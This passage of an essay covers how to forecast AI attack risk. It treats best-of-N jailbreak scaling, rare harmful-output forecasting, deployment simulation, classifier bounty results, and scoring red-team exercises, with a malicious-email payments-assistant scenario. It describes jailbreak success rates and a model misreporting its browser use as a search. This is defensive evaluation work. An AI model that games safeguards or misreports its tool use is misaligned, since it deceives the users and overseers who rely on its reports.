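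*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* describes a better method, called SABER. It assumes that the chances of success for different goals follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, and fits the curve to the number of successes for each goal. Some of the goals with no successes then count as merely difficult. The forecast for *N* attempts, based on a test with *n*, is:

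share achieved in *N* = 1 − (1 − share achieved in *n*) × (*n*/*N*)<sup>α</sup>

The exponent α comes from the fitted curve. If the red team achieves 20% of its goals within 100 attempts, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 36% if α is 0.1 and 60% if α is 0.3. Two assistants with the same result after 100 attempts could therefore have very different results after 1,000.

SABER used 100 attempts at each of 159 harmful requests to predict the success rate after 1,000 attempts. Its predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. In one case, the true rate was 92.6%, while SABER predicted 89.4% and the obvious method predicted 77.2%.

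That accuracy is impressive, but the range was narrow. The test covered three attacks, two judges and two older models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B), extrapolated only tenfold, and used the same requests and attack methods throughout. SABER also needs some successful attempts, since α cannot be determined if every attempt fails.

The number of attempts can also change which attack looks most dangerous. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that randomly alters letters succeeded less often on the first attempt than one written by a specially trained model, but more often by the fifteenth. A company that expects automated attacks should not choose its defences based on single-attempt success rates.

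### Forecasting failures before they happen

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a method for tests that have not yet produced any harmful behaviour. They give each test input an elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to it with the harmful behaviour. Two malicious e-mails may both fail in a test even though one has a one-in-a-billion chance of succeeding and the other has a one-in-500 chance. An ordinary success rate would be zero for both and would not reveal the greater risk from the second.

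Suppose the company tests 1,000 malicious e-mails and none produces a payment. It can still estimate how the risk grows with more e-mails. About one in 100 of the test e-mails has at least a one-in-a-million (10<sup>−6</sup>) chance of producing a payment, and about one in 1,000 has at least a one-in-10,000 (10<sup>−4</sup>) chance. For e-mails ten times rarer, the exponent therefore shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. Jones and colleagues found that the exponent tends to keep shrinking by the same proportion. If that pattern holds here, the worst of 10,000 e-mails will have an exponent of about 2.7, or a 0.2% chance of success, and the worst of 100,000 will have a 1.7% chance.

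The forecasting method converts each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), and plots the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of inputs that score higher. Extreme value theory, the statistics of record events such as floods, suggests that these points will often lie close to a straight line. Extending the line gives the forecast.

In their main test, Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 requests for dangerous chemical or biological information to forecast the probability that the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 such requests would produce a harmful answer. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and versions of both without safety training. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have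 been off by a factor of thousands. Because most of the probabilities were very small, the errors averaged less than two percentage points.

These experiments mostly measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, because that probability can be computed directly from the model. Real attackers would accept any useful answer. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled complete answers and checked them for a key word. Their predictions of whether the worst request would succeed in more than half of attempts were correct 75% of the time, but sampling took much more computing. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) offers a less compute-intensive way to estimate the chance of any harmful answer to a given request, which would make such forecasts more practical.

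A red team that searches for an e-mail that works does not replace this kind of estimate. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that finding a failure is different from estimating its probability. The search may find an e-mail so strange that nobody would send it, or miss a common one because the team looked in the wrong place.

### The attack missing from the test

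In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the method of Jones and colleagues on real prompts marked as toxic in a public collection of conversations. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In an example they chose to illustrate a large error, it was about 60 times too low.

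Extending a line through the highest scores can mislead, because those scores do not always lie on a straight line and because a small test may miss a rare and dangerous kind of input altogether. Suppose one malicious e-mail in 5,000 comes from a supplier's real account after a thief has taken it over. A test of 1,000 malicious e-mails will contain none of these 82% of the time. The line will then reflect only how the assistant handles crude forgeries, and extending it will predict only the worst crude forgery.

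Schwarzer and Niekum argue that no forecaster can solve this problem if the common inputs reveal little about the rare ones. They instead propose training the model until its worst scores follow the line. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60 for a password-guarding game and about 14 for a maze with traps. The language models had at most 8 billion parameters. The researchers also warn that training a model against a risk score can make that score a worse measure of risk, and they suggest checking the trained model with measurements not used in its training.

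A bigger sample will eventually include hijacked accounts, because thieves already use them, but never a technique that nobody has invented. All these forecasts assume that future attacks come from the same range as the tested ones, while a clever attacker tries to find something outside that range. Jones and colleagues say they did not study attackers who adapt to the model.

The company can use its own history to make a separate, cruder allowance for new techniques. If a new technique has appeared about twice a year, has worked for five days before the blue team stopped it, and would cost $20,000 a day, the company adds $200,000 to the expected annual loss. This figure is close to a guess, but it is better than assuming no loss. Halving the response time would reduce the expected loss by $100,000 a year.

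### Whether scores have predicted later results

OpenAI has compared safety forecasts with how its models behaved after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model and had the new model write the next reply. Automatic graders then counted instances of 20 kinds of bad behaviour, such as sexual content or lying about using a tool. After release, the researchers ran the same graders on the new model's real conversations. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

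They also tested forecasts from "challenging prompts", real prompts that had previously made a model misbehave, like those a red team collects. For behaviours whose frequency changed by at least half, these forecasts got the direction of the change right 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The simulation was right 92% of the time on the same behaviours.

The simulation predicted exact rates less well. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before seeing the results, although they had updated the method after the model's release. They expected the simulation to beat a forecast of no change from the previous model. It was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours but no better overall, partly because many of the rates had barely changed. Its worst forecast was for a behaviour in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something.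 The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, a 21-fold error.

Most of the largest errors arose because the test environment differed from the live one, not because users had changed what they asked. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the test replies and the software behind the live service. They have since fixed that difference. With a perfect copy of the live environment, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. This suggests that, for the payments assistant, testing on an accurate copy of the live system may matter more than adding another thousand test e-mails.

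Outsiders can make forecasts without private data, though less accurately. When Williams and colleagues used public conversations from 2023 and 2024 instead of recent ChatGPT traffic, the average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold. They still correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 64% of the time.

This is good evidence that a sample of ordinary use predicts ordinary misbehaviour better than a collection of difficult prompts does. But the study did not measure how often determined attackers succeed, and it excluded business customers and conversations with attached files. A red team's score might predict attackers' success much better than it predicts what ordinary users encounter. Checking this would require a large sample of real attacks, and Kaur knows of no public one.

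Anthropic's tests of its classifiers allow a comparison between successive groups of attackers. The first bounty produced no universal jailbreak, which by the calculation above is compatible with a success rate of up to 1.6% per participant. In the later public demonstration, four of 339 participants got through all eight questions, and Anthropic accepted one of their methods as fully universal, a rate of 0.3%. That rate is below the earlier limit, but it is weak evidence that a limit from one exercise predicts the results of the next. Anthropic had updated the classifiers and changed the questions between the two tests, and an automatic grader gave participants faster feedback than a real attacker would get.

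Bounty participants also failed to find a fully universal jailbreak in a later version of the system, but experts working outside the bounty found some with considerable effort and automated tools. The bounty result was therefore a reasonable guide to what similar participants could do but a poor one for experts, so evaluators should not apply a forecast for one class of attacker to another.

Comparing the scores of conventional exercises with later incidents is difficult. Locked Shields teams defend the networks of an invented country, so there are no real break-ins to count. Penetration testers do attack a real system, but its owners usually repair whatever the testers find. A company with a terrible result may fix everything and have no incidents the following year, while one with a good result changes nothing and is broken into. The scores would then seem to have no predictive value,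 or good scores would even seem to predict more break-ins, because the tests led to repairs. A fair comparison would have to record the repairs and score the system again after them.

### Testing a scoring scheme by its forecasts

Organisers can test a scoring scheme by turning its score into a forecast and publishing that forecast before the outcome is known. If specialists run 20 week-long campaigns against assistant B and four succeed, the company would forecast that 20% of such campaigns will succeed, give a range, and specify the exact version of the assistant, the attackers' budget and the definition of success. It should also publish a simple forecast for comparison, such as last year's rate, because OpenAI's study shows that assuming no change can be hard to beat.

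A second red team then attacks the same version with the same budget and instructions, and without contact with the first. The instructions must match because Feffer and colleagues found that instructions alone can change the success rate. If the second team succeeds in six of 20 campaigns, that is consistent with the forecast but only weakly supports it, because the first result is so uncertain that anything from zero to ten successes would be consistent too. If the first team had succeeded in 40 of 200 campaigns, the forecast for another 200 would be roughly 25 to 57 successes, and a wrong forecast would be much easier to detect.

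Evaluators can also use the two teams' results to estimate how many working techniques both missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking a catch, releasing it and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next one. If the first team finds 20 techniques that work, the second finds 15, and 10 are the same, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together the teams have found 25, so they have missed about 5. The estimate will be too low if both teams took the same training courses and looked in the same places. It also covers only techniques that people like them could find.

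A bug bounty can then bring in people who think differently from the red teams. Its success rate is hard to compare with the forecast, because participants choose whether to take part and when to stop. But the company can check whether each successful technique was already on the red teams' lists. If most were not, the exercise covered too little, even if its success rate was accurate.

The company can compare two scoring schemes by calculating how likely the actual result was under each one's forecast. Suppose one scheme forecasts a 20% success rate and another 5%, and a new team succeeds in four of 20 campaigns. That result is about 16 times as likely under the first forecast as under the second. Williams and colleagues judged their main forecasts with a measure of this type. A scheme might do well on one assistant by luck, so the organisers should repeat the comparison on ten or more systems.

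The company cannot leave known weaknesses in place for a year to see whether thieves find them. It can repair the working system and keep an unrepaired copy, connected to a dummy bank account, for the second red team and the bounty. It then needs to score the repaired system and make a new forecast, which it can compare with real incidents.

### Why incident records may mislead

A company that forecasts 12 thefts and records nine may have had fewer thefts than it expected, or it may have failed to detect some. Stolen payments are usually discovered when the real supplier asks for its money, which can take months, so the company should wait before judging the forecast. Other harms, such as a leaked customer list, may never be discovered, and organisations that do discover them may prefer not to disclose them.

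The company can estimate how many thefts it misses by staging test thefts without warning the staff who record incidents. If the staff notice six out of ten, the nine recorded thefts suggest a true total of about 15. With only ten staged thefts, the share that staff notice could plausibly be from 26% to 88%, so the true total could be from about ten to 34. Real thieves may also hide their work better than the testers do, which would make the true total higher.

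The assistant may change while the company is waiting. Williams and colleagues found that the rates of many behaviours varied more during a single model's deployment than between one model and the next, although changes to the system's instructions may explain part of this. The company should record which version was running during each incident and compare each forecast only with incidents involving the version it was made for. If updates arrive every month, there may be too few incidents per version to judge the forecasts, and the company will have to rely more on tests of saved copies.

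Attackers change too, sometimes because of the exercise. A published jailbreak may attract hundreds of imitators, while a reputation for good security may send opportunists elsewhere and leave mainly specialists. The company should therefore check the number of attacks, the chance of success and the loss per theft separately. Suppose it expected opportunists to make 1,000 attacks, each with a 1% chance of success, and so forecast ten thefts, but 30 occurred. If its mail records show 3,000 attacks, the 1% estimate was right, and the company should revise its forecast of the number of attacks, not its scoring scheme.
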